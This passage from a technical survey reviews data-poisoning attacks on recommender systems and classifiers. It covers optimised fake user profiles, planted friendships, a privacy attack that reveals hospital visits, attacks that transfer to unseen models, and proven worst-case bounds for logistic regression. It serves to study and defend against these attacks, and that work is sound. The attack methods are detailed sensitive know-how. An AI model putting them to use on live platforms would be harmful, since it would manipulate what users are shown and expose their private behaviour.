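Fang and colleagues state that this search is NP-hard, citing research on the spread of influence through social networks. They also prove that F is submodular, meaning that adding a user to a set never increases F by more than adding the same user to a smaller set within it. By a standard theorem, a greedy algorithm that adds the best remaining user at each step therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

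The problem is much easier than this suggests, because F is a sum of non-negative numbers and the best set is therefore the users with the largest influences. If four users have influences of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the best pair is the first two, which can be found by sorting. The greedy algorithm picks users in this order, so it achieves 100 per cent of the best value. F has none of the overlap that makes the social-network problem hard, where two people may reach the same friends and so have less joint influence than the sum of their separate influences.

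The guarantee also doesn't cover the hit ratio. Adding up individual influences can misjudge the effect of removing a group, and taking absolute values prevents opposite effects from cancelling. The formula also requires inverting the full Hessian, which is generally impossible in matrix factorisation because rotating the factors leaves the loss unchanged. In any case, users whose ratings strongly affect predictions for the target item don't necessarily have recommendation lists that it can easily enter. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) addresses how easily the item can enter each user's list. It criticises earlier methods for dividing the fake users evenly among the people they want to reach, although some of those people are much harder to influence than others.

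### Results on Yelp and Amazon data

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on 504,713 Yelp ratings by 11,534 users and on 88,639 Amazon ratings of digital music by 8,844 users. The attacker knew the model and all the data, and each fake user rated 20 filler items. The table shows the average HR@10 on Yelp, in per cent, for ten randomly chosen targets as the ratio of fake to genuine users varies. Without an attack, the average was 0.15 per cent.

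| Attack | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' projected gradient ascent | 2.24 | 16.23 | 41.62 | 64.42 |
| Ranking loss over 400 random users | 2.58 | 16.47 | 41.73 | 65.32 |
| Ranking loss over all users | 6.19 | 23.04 | 43.23 | 68.06 |
| Ranking loss over 400 influential users | 6.43 | 22.62 | 44.15 | 68.13 |
| Ranking loss over all users, weighted by influence | 6.98 | 23.12 | 44.98 | 69.24 |

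The ranking loss helps most when there are few fake users. With 0.3 per cent fake users, the influential-user attack has nearly three times the hit ratio of the older attack, but with 5 per cent its hit ratio is only 6 per cent higher. The pattern is similar on the music data. With 0.5 per cent fake users, the influential-user attack raised HR@10 from 0.17 per cent to 15.21 per cent, compared with 9.45 per cent for the older attack.

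Choosing influential users is clearly better than choosing 400 at random, but barely better than using everyone. It beat using everyone in nine of ten comparisons across the two data sets, always by less than two percentage points. These results are averages over ten targets with no measure of spread, so the advantage over using everyone is uncertain.

The hit ratios are very high for so few fake users. On Yelp, with 58 fake users (0.5 per cent), the target was recommended to about 2,600 people. However, the average business in the data has only 20 ratings, so the fake users typically supply about three quarters of a random target's ratings, all of them top marks. The average music item has fewer than six ratings. An item with thousands of genuine ratings would be much harder to promote with the same number of fake users.

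### Recommenders built on neural networks

Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. NeuMF represents each user by an ID number instead of a row of ratings, so the gradient cannot pass back to the ratings through the network's input. The researchers wrote down the bilevel problem but considered it too slow to solve, because every small change to a fake profile would require retraining the network.

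They replaced it with a single "poison model". For each new account, they first train a copy of the recommender normally, with a fake user who has interacted only with the target. They then continue training on

L + λG,

where L is the recommender's own loss and G rewards promoting the target. The result imitates a recommender that an attack has already compromised. The items it scores most highly for the fake user become that account's filler items, with a discount for items that earlier accounts have used. This resembles the penalty method described earlier, which also trains a model on a mixture of the two objectives. The difference is that Huang and colleagues never compute how the planted data would change the model. They assume that data which fit the compromised model will also help to produce it.

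The attacker added 5 per cent fake users, each with 30 filler items. On a MovieLens data set of 6,040 users and 3,706 films, HR@10 for random targets rose from 0.17 to 0.99 per cent. A bandwagon attack reached 0.80 per cent, and Li and colleagues' attack only 0.60, less than random profiles achieved. For unpopular targets on the music site Last.fm, HR@10 rose from 0.03 to 1.61 per cent, against 1.18 for the best alternatives. On MovieLens, three hundred fake users put a random film on about 60 people's lists. This is a far smaller effect than Fang and colleagues found, though the data and the model both differ.

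Much of the effect comes from the fake users' interactions with the target. On a smaller MovieLens data set, the attack raised HR@10 from 0.25 to 1.51 per cent, but only to 0.64 per cent when Huang and colleagues no longer made every fake user select the target. Without that requirement, the other attacks had almost no effect.

### Contrastive recommenders

Contrastive learning adds a second task to a recommender's training. The system makes two slightly altered versions of its data and learns to give the same user or item similar vectors in both, while pushing the vectors of different users and items apart. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that this makes it easier for attackers to promote individual items. Ordinary training places users' vectors near those of popular items and far from those of obscure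 items. Contrastive training spreads the vectors out, which brings obscure items, including the typical target of an attack, closer to more users.

Their attack, CLeaR, exploits this with a two-part outer objective. One part rewards moving the target above the last item on each user's list, and the other rewards spreading the vectors out further. When the matrix Z of all user and item vectors has a few large singular values, the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. CLeaR estimates the dominant direction by multiplying a random vector by ZᵀZ, and penalises the part of Z that lies along that direction. This avoids a full singular value decomposition in every round.

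The theoretical support for the second part is incomplete. The paper derives an upper bound on the contrastive loss in terms of singular values, then treats minimising the bound as equivalent to minimising the loss. Lowering the bound limits how large the loss can be, but the loss may not fall. The experiments give better support. CLeaR was allowed 1 per cent fake users, none with more interactions than the average genuine user. On the product-review site Epinions, against a contrastive model called SSL4Rec, HR@50 was zero without an attack. Spreading alone raised it to 1.58 per cent, ranking alone to 3.59 per cent, and both together to 5.56 per cent.

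Against LightGCN, a model without contrastive learning, the same attack reached 0.95 per cent. Even random profiles did better against SSL4Rec (0.82 per cent) than against LightGCN (0.42 per cent), so the weakness does not depend on CLeaR's objective. The danger varies widely between data sets. On Yelp, CLeaR's best HR@50 was below 0.03 per cent. On Epinions, the best earlier attack on SSL4Rec had already reached 5.12 per cent, so CLeaR's objective added little there.

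### Planted friendships

Some recommenders assume that friends have similar tastes. The model that Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Social Recommender Systems*, attacked in 2019 adds a term to the matrix factorisation loss,

β Σ gᵢf ‖uᵢ − u_f‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of friends i and f, and gᵢf is the cosine similarity of their ratings. Training therefore pulls friends' vectors together, most strongly when they have rated the same items in similar proportions. The attacker can plant friendships as well as ratings. A friendship moves a genuine user's vector directly, whereas planted ratings mainly act through the vectors of items.

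The outer objective sums g over the listed items, as in Fang and colleagues' loss but with b = 1, and covers only a chosen group of target users. For each fake account, the attack alternately improves the ratings with the friendships fixed and the friendships with the ratings fixed, rounding both. Hu and colleagues called this the first systematic study of such attacks, although Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 "relation attack" on social recommenders that used a fixed rule.

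The experiments used a single fake account on FilmTrust, a film-rating site with 1,642 users. In the first experiment, the account had one friendship and tried to promote 100 films to each of three people. The success rate rose from 10 per cent without fake ratings to at most about 30 per cent with up to 40 fake ratings. The test was easy because the 100 films had the person's highest predicted ratings, and ten were already on the person's recommendation list.

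In the second experiment, the account could give only one rating but could make up to 14 friends, and it tried to promote a film to groups of 66 and 51 connected users. Some people received the recommendation without being friends with the account. Hu and colleagues say that victims in the smaller group outnumbered the planted friendships whenever there were fewer than ten friendships. But their plotted success rates reach only around 14 per cent, or seven people, so this can hold only up to about six friendships. None of the target users had rated the promoted film, so if the account's only rating was for that film, its similarity to each of them was zero and a direct friendship had no effect. Any effect of the friendships had to come from a rating of another film or through users outside the group.

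### Revealing what people have done

The outer objective can be to expose private information rather than to affect sales or accuracy. In *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques* (2020), Hidano, Murakami and colleagues used planted ratings to find out who had visited a hospital. The ratings link the hospital to a few harmless "decoy" places, so that the system recommends the decoys mainly to people who have visited the hospital. Anyone who shares those recommendations then reveals the visit.

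The attacker minimises

Σₓ Σᵧ ‖vₓ − v*ᵧ‖² + Σₓ ‖vₓ − v*ₓ‖² + μ‖V* − V‖²,

where x runs over sensitive items, y over decoys, and an asterisk marks vectors after the attack. The first term moves the decoys to where the sensitive item was, and the second keeps the sensitive item in place. Without a fixed reference point, the attacker could make the items similar by shrinking all their vectors to zero, and the system would then recommend none of them. The last term limits other changes, to make the attack harder to detect.

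Unlike objectives that depend only on predictions, this one changes if retraining rotates all the vectors together. For example, a quarter turn that moves a film's vector from (2.0, 1.0) to (−1.0, 2.0) gives a squared distance of 10. The attacker therefore has to keep the old and new vectors aligned when calculating the objective, for instance by starting the retraining from the old ones.

The inner model is alternating minimisation. The attacker knows the item vectors but not the genuine ratings, which would already reveal the secret, and so uses random user vectors in place of the real ones. Hidano and colleagues also optimise the choice of items, which Li and colleagues made at random. To do this, they replace the limit of B items with a limit on the sum of the absolute ratings, then keep the B items with the largest absolute ratings.

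The attack was tested on Foursquare check-ins from 1,722 people in Manhattan, 18 of whom had visited the hospital. It used 86 fake users, 5 per cent of the total, with 15 places each. Everyone whose list of five recommendations included all three decoys had visited the hospital, and this identified half of the 18. Random guesses would be right 1 per cent of the time. On MovieLens, the attacker tried to identify people who had given five stars to a film about adultery. The guesses were right 74.6 per cent of the time and found 23.5 per cent of those people.

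These figures come from attacks with μ = 0, where a detector trained on genuine profiles caught every fake account. With μ = 10 on Foursquare, the detector caught fewer than half the fake accounts, but the share of correct guesses fell to 70.8 per cent and the share of visitors found fell to 23.3 per cent.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes a target item by linking it to a "trigger" item that is easier to promote. It optimises fake profiles to promote the trigger and includes the target in them, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. On Amazon book data, with fake users equal to 0.1 per cent of the user base, the target's HR@20 was 1.14 per cent in a matrix factorisation model for clicks, while the closest comparable attack achieved zero. With half as many fake users, IndirectAD's result fell to 0.38 per cent.

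## When the attacker does not know the model

Most of the experiments described so far use the same kind of model to design the fake users and to measure their effect. An outsider can rarely do this, because platforms seldom publish their algorithms. The attacker instead has to design the fake users against a surrogate model and rely on transfer, the extent to which those users also affect the victim model.

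Let D_s be the planted data that solve the bilevel problem for the surrogate. The attacker hopes that

A(θᵥ*(D_s)) ≈ the maximum of A(θᵥ*(D_p)) over all D_p in F,

where θᵥ* stands for the parameters that the victim model learns. In other words, the best data against the surrogate should be nearly the best data against the victim. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data*, state the usual reasoning: if two models both recommend well on the same data, an attacker can use the data that poison one against the other. Tang and colleagues are more cautious and say that transfer is possible if the models share similar properties.

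A substitute model that recommends as well as the target can still respond differently to fake ratings. Suppose that nine people have all rated a film 0 on a scale from −2 to 2. A model that predicts the mean rating and one that predicts the median both fit these ratings perfectly. If the attacker adds a rating of 2, the mean rises to 0.2, while the median stays at 0.

Not knowing the data is a separate handicap from not knowing the model. An attacker who has all the data can train any surrogate, and can go wrong only in choosing the model. An attacker with partial data may choose the right type of model and still learn the wrong vectors. The term "black-box" does not specify how much data the attacker has. Mao and colleagues use it for an attacker who holds the records of half the users, while Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, use it for one who has no records.

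### All the data, but not the model

Tang and colleagues tested transfer on check-ins from Gowalla, a social network on which people recorded the places they visited. The data covered 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, and 99.7 per cent of the possible user-venue pairs had no check-in. The attacker saw all the training data and added 131 fake users, equal to 1 per cent of the genuine users, to promote five venues at once. The attacker used WRMF as the surrogate and unrolled the last tenth of its training steps. Tang and colleagues then trained six victim models from scratch on the poisoned data.

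The table gives HR@50 as a percentage, counting a hit when any of the five venues appears in a user's list. Popular venues are the top 5 per cent by number of clicks, and obscure venues are the bottom half.

| Victim model | Popular, clean | Popular, attacked | Obscure, clean | Obscure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 10.14 | 14.05 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| Item autoencoder | 10.43 | 12.68 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
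| NeuMF | 11.77 | 12.54 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| Mult-VAE (autoencoder for users' histories) | 9.57 | 16.82 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| CML (uses distances, not inner products) | 11.59 | 15.95 | 0.19 | 1.74 |
| ItemCF (item-to-item neighbourhoods) | 14.98 | 25.54 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

On WRMF, the attack put popular venues on about 510 more people's lists and obscure venues on about 230 more. The relative gain was larger for obscure venues, whose hit ratio rose 37-fold, compared with 39 per cent for popular ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote. Obscure venues did have the smaller absolute gain on five of the six models, but on NeuMF they gained 1.57 percentage points and popular ones 0.77.

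Tang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of obscure venues start farther from those of genuine users. The training loss has an opposite effect because, by the formula for item vectors, a fake rating moves an item further when few other people have rated it. An obscure venue is therefore easier to move but must move further than a popular one, which already ranks just below many users' recommendation lists.

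An attack does not always weaken when used on a different model. For popular venues, the fake users added 3.9 points on WRMF, the model they were designed against, but 7.3 on Mult-VAE and 10.6 on ItemCF. Matching the surrogate to the victim still helped for WRMF and the item autoencoder, each of which was most affected by fake users optimised against it.

Solving the surrogate's problem more accurately does not always produce a better attack on another model. With WRMF as the surrogate, attacks computed by unrolling usually transferred much better than those from the older method, which uses alternating minimisation and only the direct term of the gradient. With the autoencoder as the surrogate, unrolling transferred no better than the direct term in most cases.

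### Part of the data

Platforms may withhold some interactions or alter them to protect privacy. Zhang and colleagues designed RAPU-G, an attack that works from such data. It keeps the bilevel problem but changes how the surrogate model trains. For each user and each item, RAPU-G estimates the share of interactions that the platform left in the data and the share of those that are unaltered. For each user-item pair, it then averages the user's and the item's shares to estimate how likely the platform was to delete or alter the entry.

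A genuine entry should be close to the surrogate's prediction, and an altered one close to the average of the whole table. The method compares each entry with both values to estimate the probability that it is genuine, then uses that probability as the entry's weight. It alternates between updating these weights and training the surrogate.

For example, the paper initially sets all the ratios to 0.8 and the spread of the entries to 0.3. If the average cell is 0.06, an empty cell for which the surrogate predicts 0 gets a weight of 0.68. An empty cell for which it predicts 0.9 gets only 0.02, because the platform has probably deleted or altered a click there. The procedure is partly circular, because the surrogate's own predictions determine which data count in its training, so evidence against a wrong early prediction gets little weight.

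Zhang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens and Amazon video data, removing 10 per cent of the interactions at random and adding 10 per cent of random alterations. They used WRMF as the surrogate. On MovieLens, adding 1 per cent fake users raised HR@50 for a set of five films from 5.4 to 7.8 per cent on WRMF and from 6.8 to 8.6 per cent on LightGCN, which averages the vectors of connected users and items. With the same incomplete data, Tang and colleagues' method reached 7.2 per cent on WRMF and 7.8 per cent on LightGCN.

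The effect on Amazon videos was far larger. With 5 per cent fake users, HR@50 rose from 0.7 to 17.1 per cent on WRMF and from 2.3 to 49.8 per cent on LightGCN. LightGCN was much easier to attack on these data, since even random profiles raised its hit ratio to 14.9 per cent.

RAPU-G beat Tang and colleagues' method in all 24 comparisons, but its treatment of missing data may not be the only reason, since it also uses a different ranking loss and steers the fake users towards popular items. The test was also fairly mild, because deleting data at random thins out every user's history evenly, whereas a real attacker may have no data on whole groups of users, such as everyone with a private profile.

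A simpler version, RAPU-R, avoids repeated retraining. It calculates which direction would move the target's vector closer to those of genuine users, then picks popular items that would give a fake user the preferences needed to move it that way. It ran more than ten times as fast as Tang and colleagues' method and beat it in 11 of the 24 comparisons.

Mao and colleagues' attack, IndirectAD, also uses partial data. The attacker trains a WRMF surrogate on half the platform's users, and the victim model trains on all of them. To choose the trigger item, the attacker runs one optimisation step for each candidate and keeps the item that reduces the attack loss most.

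The hit ratio of 1.14 per cent on Amazon book data, mentioned earlier, came from adding only ten fake users when WRMF was the victim. The hit ratio was 0.76 per cent on both the item autoencoder and Mult-VAE. These percentages probably represent only 12 and 8 people respectively, because all the hit ratios for this test are multiples of 0.0952 per cent, or one person in 1,050.

Those people also had similar reading habits, which makes it easier to find a trigger that appeals to all of them. When the attacker instead targeted a random third of the users, the hit ratio on WRMF was 0.40 per cent. On MovieLens, a single fake user raised HR@20 by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, but this gain may be noise, because the results without any attack differed by up to 0.6 points between two runs.

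### Only the recommendations

The attacker in *Reverse Attack* has no ratings data and does not know the algorithm, but can see what the site recommends to ordinary visitors. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues recorded the similar items shown beside each product on sites such as Amazon and Airbnb. On MovieLens, they rated films from new accounts and recorded the resulting recommendations.

The surrogate is a map of the items rather than a full recommender. Each item has a vector, and training places it closer to the items the site recommends with it than to other items, with the highest-ranked recommendations closest. The attacker looks for a new map that places the target items near as many other items as possible, with a penalty on the total movement. The printed formula adds this penalty to a quantity the attacker maximises, which would reward movement, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The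 attacker then works out which pairs of items should appear together more often and builds fake users from those pairs and some popular items.

This procedure has no inner problem, because the attacker never retrains a recommender on the fake users. The attacker therefore cannot check whether those users would produce the intended map.

The surrogate reproduced 97 per cent of the top five live recommendations for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. For Amazon as a whole, it reproduced 75 per cent of the top five but only 50 per cent of the top 20. However, the researchers drew the test items from the collection they had used for training, and in Manhattan they tested all 5,000 listings. The figures therefore show how well the surrogate fits lists it was trained on, and are weaker evidence of how well it predicts recommendations on the rest of a site.

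The researchers ran the attack itself on local copies of public data. On a small MovieLens data set, against matrix factorisation trained by alternating least squares, 1 per cent fake users won 2.6 per cent of the places in users' top-ten lists for ten target films. Random profiles won 0.9 per cent, and Li and colleagues' attack, with full knowledge of the data and the model, won 4.8 per cent. With 5 per cent fake users, *Reverse Attack* won 25.4 per cent of the places and Li and colleagues' attack won 30.6 per cent. The less informed attack therefore achieved about 54 per cent of the fully informed attack's result with 1 per cent fake users, and about 83 per cent with 5 per cent. Li and colleagues' method uses only part of the gradient and falls short of what full knowledge allows, so these comparisons understate how much an attacker loses by knowing less.

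The budget also leaves out the accounts used to gather information. For each public data set, the researchers collected 100,000 samples of recommendations, and the method as they describe it takes each sample from a separate account, even though the small MovieLens data set has fewer than 1,000 genuine users.

### Optimising against the worst nearby model

An attack may exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Xie and colleagues call this overfitting to the surrogate, and Sharpness-Aware Poisoning, published in April 2026, adds a third level to the bilevel problem to reduce it. Let ℓ(θ) be the attack loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. The attacker looks for planted data that

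minimise over D_p in F the maximum of ℓ(θ* + Δ) over all shifts Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ* minimises the training loss as before. The attacker trains the surrogate, shifts its parameters a distance ε in the direction that harms the attack most, and then improves the fake users against the shifted model. If g is the gradient of ℓ at θ*, the most harmful small shift is approximately εg/‖g‖, and it raises the attack loss to about

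ℓ(θ*) + ε‖g‖.

The second term favours attacks that do not depend on the exact parameter values. Suppose that one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.00 with a gradient of length 4, and another gives 1.10 with a gradient of length 1. An ordinary attack selects the first set because its loss is lower. With ε = 0.05, the losses after the worst shift are 1.20 and 1.15, so the new method selects the second set. Computing the shift takes only one more gradient per round, which lengthened one attack from 465 to 483 seconds.

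Xie and colleagues added this third level to several existing attacks, including the one by Tang and colleagues. The table shows HR@20 as a percentage for five target films on MovieLens-1M, with WRMF as the surrogate. The attacker knew all the data and had 60 fake users, 1 per cent of the number of genuine users. Each figure is an average over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Victim model | Clean | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the third level |
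|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 ± 0.5 | 7.43 ± 0.4 | 7.83 ± 0.2 |
| BPR (learns from pairs of items) | 2.94 ± 0.3 | 3.33 ± 0.3 | 4.34 ± 0.2 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 ± 0.7 | 4.91 ± 0.3 | 6.42 ± 0.2 |
| SGL (contrastive) | 1.71 ± 0.2 | 1.96 ± 0.1 | 2.29 ± 0.2 |
| SimGCL (contrastive) | 1.52 ± 0.04 | 2.03 ± 0.05 | 2.34 ± 0.05 |

The third level added 0.4 points on WRMF, no more than the standard deviation of the earlier attack. It helped more on the other architectures, which is what we would expect if it reduces overfitting. The hit ratio was about 30 per cent higher than the earlier attack's on BPR and LightGCN, and 15 to 17 per cent higher on the contrastive models.

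The SimGCL row may be unreliable. In a second table, for attacks that use LightGCN as the surrogate, Xie and colleagues give SimGCL's hit ratio on clean data as 2.42 per cent instead of 1.52. Clean results should not depend on the attacker's surrogate, and 2.42 is higher than either attacked figure in the row above. The second table also repeats the sharpness-aware results for WRMF and BPR exactly, despite the different surrogate. At least one of the tables probably contains an error.

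The effect was much smaller on a larger catalogue. On Amazon book data with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, Tang and colleagues' attack raised HR@20 on WRMF from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent, and the third level raised it to 0.19 per cent. Adding 526 fake users put a target book on the lists of about 17 more people.

### Does the proof explain the transfer?

Xie and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attack loss for the victim model:

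ℓ(θᵥ) ≤ ℓ(θ*) + ε‖g‖ + Kε²/2,

where K limits how quickly the gradient of ℓ can change. The proof assumes that the victim's parameters θᵥ lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. Moving that far can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖ to first order, and the last term covers the curvature. The algebra is sound, and the sharpness-aware attack does approximately minimise the first two terms.

The assumption about distance is a problem because rotating all the user and item vectors together can move the parameters a long way without changing any prediction. Xie and colleagues argue that different recommenders' solutions should not lie far apart, since they represent the same data with such vectors. But the quarter turn in the earlier example moved one user and one film a combined distance of 3.9, while Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for the whole model.

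The version of MovieLens-1M used has 6,014 users and 3,232 films. Even if each user and film were represented by a single number, a total distance of 0.05 would allow a typical change of only about 0.0005 per number. Two training runs of the same model from different random starting points would normally differ by more than that.

With a different architecture, the bound fails for another reason. The proof compares one attack loss ℓ at two nearby points, but each architecture has its own ℓ, because the loss depends on how a model turns its parameters into scores. LightGCN, for example, averages the vectors of neighbouring users and items before it takes inner products, so it can give different scores from WRMF even with identical vectors.

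The bound therefore applies to a victim that has the surrogate's architecture and almost the same trained parameters. The evidence for transfer between architectures comes from the experiments. These may slightly favour the attacker, because Xie and colleagues compared five values of ε with LightGCN as the victim and found that moderate values worked best. An attacker who cannot see the victim's results could not make that comparison.

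### From benchmarks to live platforms

All five studies use public data sets, many of them old. The Gowalla check-ins come from a collection described in 2011, and the Amazon reviews in *Reverse Attack* end in July 2014. The experiments also train each victim model offline, on a fixed table that already contains every fake user. On a live site, real users keep adding data, and the fake accounts must avoid removal until the next training run.

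Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as direct evidence about commercial platforms. An attacker on such a platform would also face the cost of creating accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and bot and fraud detection. Some of the studies test whether a detector can find the fake users, but none reproduces all of a platform's defences.

Researchers have attacked live sites in other ways. Mao and colleagues cite two teams. Xing and colleagues used forged web requests to add fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon, and Yang and colleagues attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. According to Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, Xing's team distorted only part of YouTube's recommender, and Yang's team planted fake joint visits to pairs of items, chosen by linear optimisation. Planted activity has therefore changed real recommendations, but neither team tested fake users optimised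 by retraining a surrogate.

None of the five studies measured its attack on a deployed recommender. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues came closest by training their surrogate on live recommendations from Amazon, Airbnb, NetEase Music and MovieLens, but for ethical reasons they added fake users only to their local data.

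## How near these attacks come to the worst case

An attack that succeeds in an experiment proves that an attacker can do at least that much damage. The owner of a system also needs to know how much worse an attack could be. The bilevel problem seems to answer this, because the maximum of its outer objective over F, the set of everything the attack budget allows, should be the most harm that anyone with that budget can do.

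This argument depends on four premises. Training has to produce the model the attacker assumed. F has to match what real attackers can do. The objective has to measure the harm that matters. Finally, the search has to find the global maximum, since other attacks may do more harm than a local maximum.

### The model, the budget and the objective

An attacker who is wrong about how the model is trained can misjudge the attack's effect, even in the one-number example. If they overlook a penalty of λ = 10, they expect twice the real effect, although a rating of 2 is still the best choice. With a non-convex model, training may end at a different minimum from the one the attacker assumed, and the data they planted may then no longer be the best choice.

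The worst case depends on F, because enlarging F can raise the maximum but never lower it. In their attacks on logistic regression, Costa and colleagues let the planted features take any value between 0 and 1, including values that no real example could have, which can make the maximum too high. They also fix the planted labels in advance, alternating between the two classes. An attacker who could choose the labels might do more damage.

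The percentage of planted data does not fully describe a budget either. Lu and colleagues kept planted images at 3 per cent of the training data and found that two earlier attacks became weaker as the training set grew. Many early experiments used 100 or 1,000 training examples, so they probably overstate the danger to larger systems at the same percentage.

Most availability attacks maximise a loss, while the owner cares about wrong decisions. Suppose a spam filter gives a genuine email a 60 per cent chance of being spam, and an attack raises this to 90 per cent. The loss on that email rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but the filter would have blocked it anyway. Something similar may have happened in Costa and colleagues' tests on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. When they raised the planted share from 5 to 20 per cent, the total loss on the clean training emails grew from about 908 to 998, but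 the fall in test accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 percentage points.

### Turning two levels into one

The search for a global maximum usually starts with a single-level reformulation, which replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions:

maximise A(θ) over D_p in F and θ, subject to ∂L/∂θ (D ∪ D_p, θ) = 0.

A solver can now treat the parameters as ordinary unknowns and adjust them together with the planted data. If L is convex in θ, the equation holds only at a minimum, so the new problem has the same solutions as the old one. When the parameters have constraints of their own, a longer list of conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, replaces the equation.

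In the one-number example, the task is to maximise θ subject to (10 + λ)θ = p, with p between −2 and 2. This problem is linear, so any solver can find the answer. Most cases are harder because the attacker also chooses features, which the model multiplies by its parameters.

Suppose that a model predicts a response of w times x. It has one genuine example, with x = 1 and a response of 0.5. The attacker adds another with a response of 1 and any x between −1 and 1. Training minimises (0.5 − w)² + (1 − xw)², so the optimality condition is

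(1 + x²)w = 0.5 + x.

The inner problem is convex, but the single-level problem is not. Its constraint contains the product x²w, and the points that satisfy it lie on a curve. Averaging two points on the curve generally gives a point off it. For example, training gives w = −0.25 at x = −1 and w = 0.75 at x = 1. The average of these two points is x = 0, w = 0.25, but training at x = 0 gives w = 0.5.

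An attacker who wants to increase the squared error on the genuine example faces two local maxima. A search from any positive x ends near x = 0.62, where the error is 0.10, while a search from any negative x ends at x = −1, where the error is 0.56. An attacker who tried only positive starting points would miss most of the possible damage.

Global solvers use spatial branch-and-bound. They replace each product of unknowns with a looser condition that is easier to handle, then solve this relaxed problem to get an upper bound on the damage. They then split the range of the unknowns into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each piece. When the upper bound equals the damage done by the best attack found so far, that attack is the global maximum. Until then, the worst-case damage lies between those two values.

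The bound is tighter when the solver starts with a narrower range for each unknown. If two unknowns both equal 0.5 and the starting range for each is 0 to 1, the standard relaxation allows their product to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the starting range for each is 0.4 to 0.6, the relaxation limits the product to between 0.24 and 0.26, close to the true value of 0.25.

Matrix factorisation poses a further problem because its training loss is not convex, so the optimality conditions also hold at points that are not minima. In the earlier model with one fake user and one film, a planted rating of 5 leads to u = v = 2 and a prediction of 4 stars. The conditions also hold at u = v = 0, a saddle point where the training loss is 25 instead of 9. A solver could therefore treat a prediction of 0 as a possible result of planting a 5, although ordinary training would almost never end there. An upper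 bound on the damage would still be valid, but it could be much too high.

### An attack and a bound for logistic regression

Costa and colleagues' 2026 paper is a serious attempt to find both numbers, for a model whose training is convex. Logistic regression gives each example a score, β·x, where β holds the model's coefficients. Let z be this score with its sign chosen so that a positive z means the model favours the wrong class. The loss on the example is then the softplus function,

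φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

Its slope is the sigmoid function, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which appears in the optimality conditions once for every example. Because the sigmoid is not convex, a solver would normally have to relax it each time. Costa and colleagues avoid this with the convex conjugate of softplus,

φ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a), for a between 0 and 1.

The Fenchel gap, φ(z) + φ*(a) − az, measures how far a is from the sigmoid of z. It is zero when a equals the sigmoid of z and positive otherwise. For z = 0, the sigmoid is 0.5, so a = 0.5 gives a gap of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, while a = 0.8 gives 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.

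The next step combines the gaps for all the examples into one condition. If a replaces the sigmoid, the optimality condition becomes

Σ sᵢaᵢxᵢ + 2λβ = 0,

where sᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Taking the inner product with β gives Σ aᵢzᵢ = −2λ‖β‖², so the sum of all the gaps equals

Σ [φ(zᵢ) + φ*(aᵢ)] + 2λ‖β‖².

This expression is convex. None of the gaps can be negative, so requiring the expression to be no greater than zero forces every gap to zero. One convex inequality therefore replaces all the sigmoid equations. The same substitutions turn the attacker's objective into a concave function, which is easy to maximise.

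The features xₖ of a planted example are also unknown, so the optimality condition still contains the products aₖxₖ. Costa and colleagues treat each product as a new unknown, hₖ, which makes the condition linear. A solver can recover the features afterwards by dividing hₖ by aₖ. The remaining difficulty is the relation

aₖzₖ = sₖ β·hₖ,

which contains only bilinear terms, meaning products of two unknowns. There is one product on the left and one per feature on the right. For Spambase with 20 per cent planted data, this amounts to about 16,000 products.

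To put bounds on the unknowns, Costa and colleagues prove that the length of β is less than √(N log 2 / 2λ), where N is the number of clean and planted examples together. This is because every example has a loss of log 2 when β = 0, and the trained model has to do at least as well overall, so the penalty rules out very large coefficients. For 100 examples and λ = 1, the bound is 5.9. It also implies bounds on the scores and on a, and solving some small convex problems beforehand tightens many of these bounds.

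They tested the method on eight data sets, using 30 per cent of each for training and adding poisoned examples equal to between 5 and 20 per cent of the training set. The table shows the total loss on the clean training data under the best attack found, the lowest proven upper bound, and the gap between them as a percentage of the attack's loss. These figures come from one random split of the data. The last two columns show the average percentage-point drop in test accuracy over five splits for attacks found by a local search.

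| Data set | Best attack, 5% planted | Proven bound, 5% | Gap, 5% | Gap, 20% | Accuracy lost, 5% | Accuracy lost, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% | 70.3% | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Stock market direction | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% | 16.4% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Glass fragments | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9.0% | 27.8% | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Colleges | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23.1% | 27.2% | 14.4 | 18.5 |
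| Orange juice brands | 150.4 | 180.4 | 19.9% | 31.6% | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4% | 25.7% | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Radar signals | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18.3% | 23.5% | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 26.0 | 26.7 |

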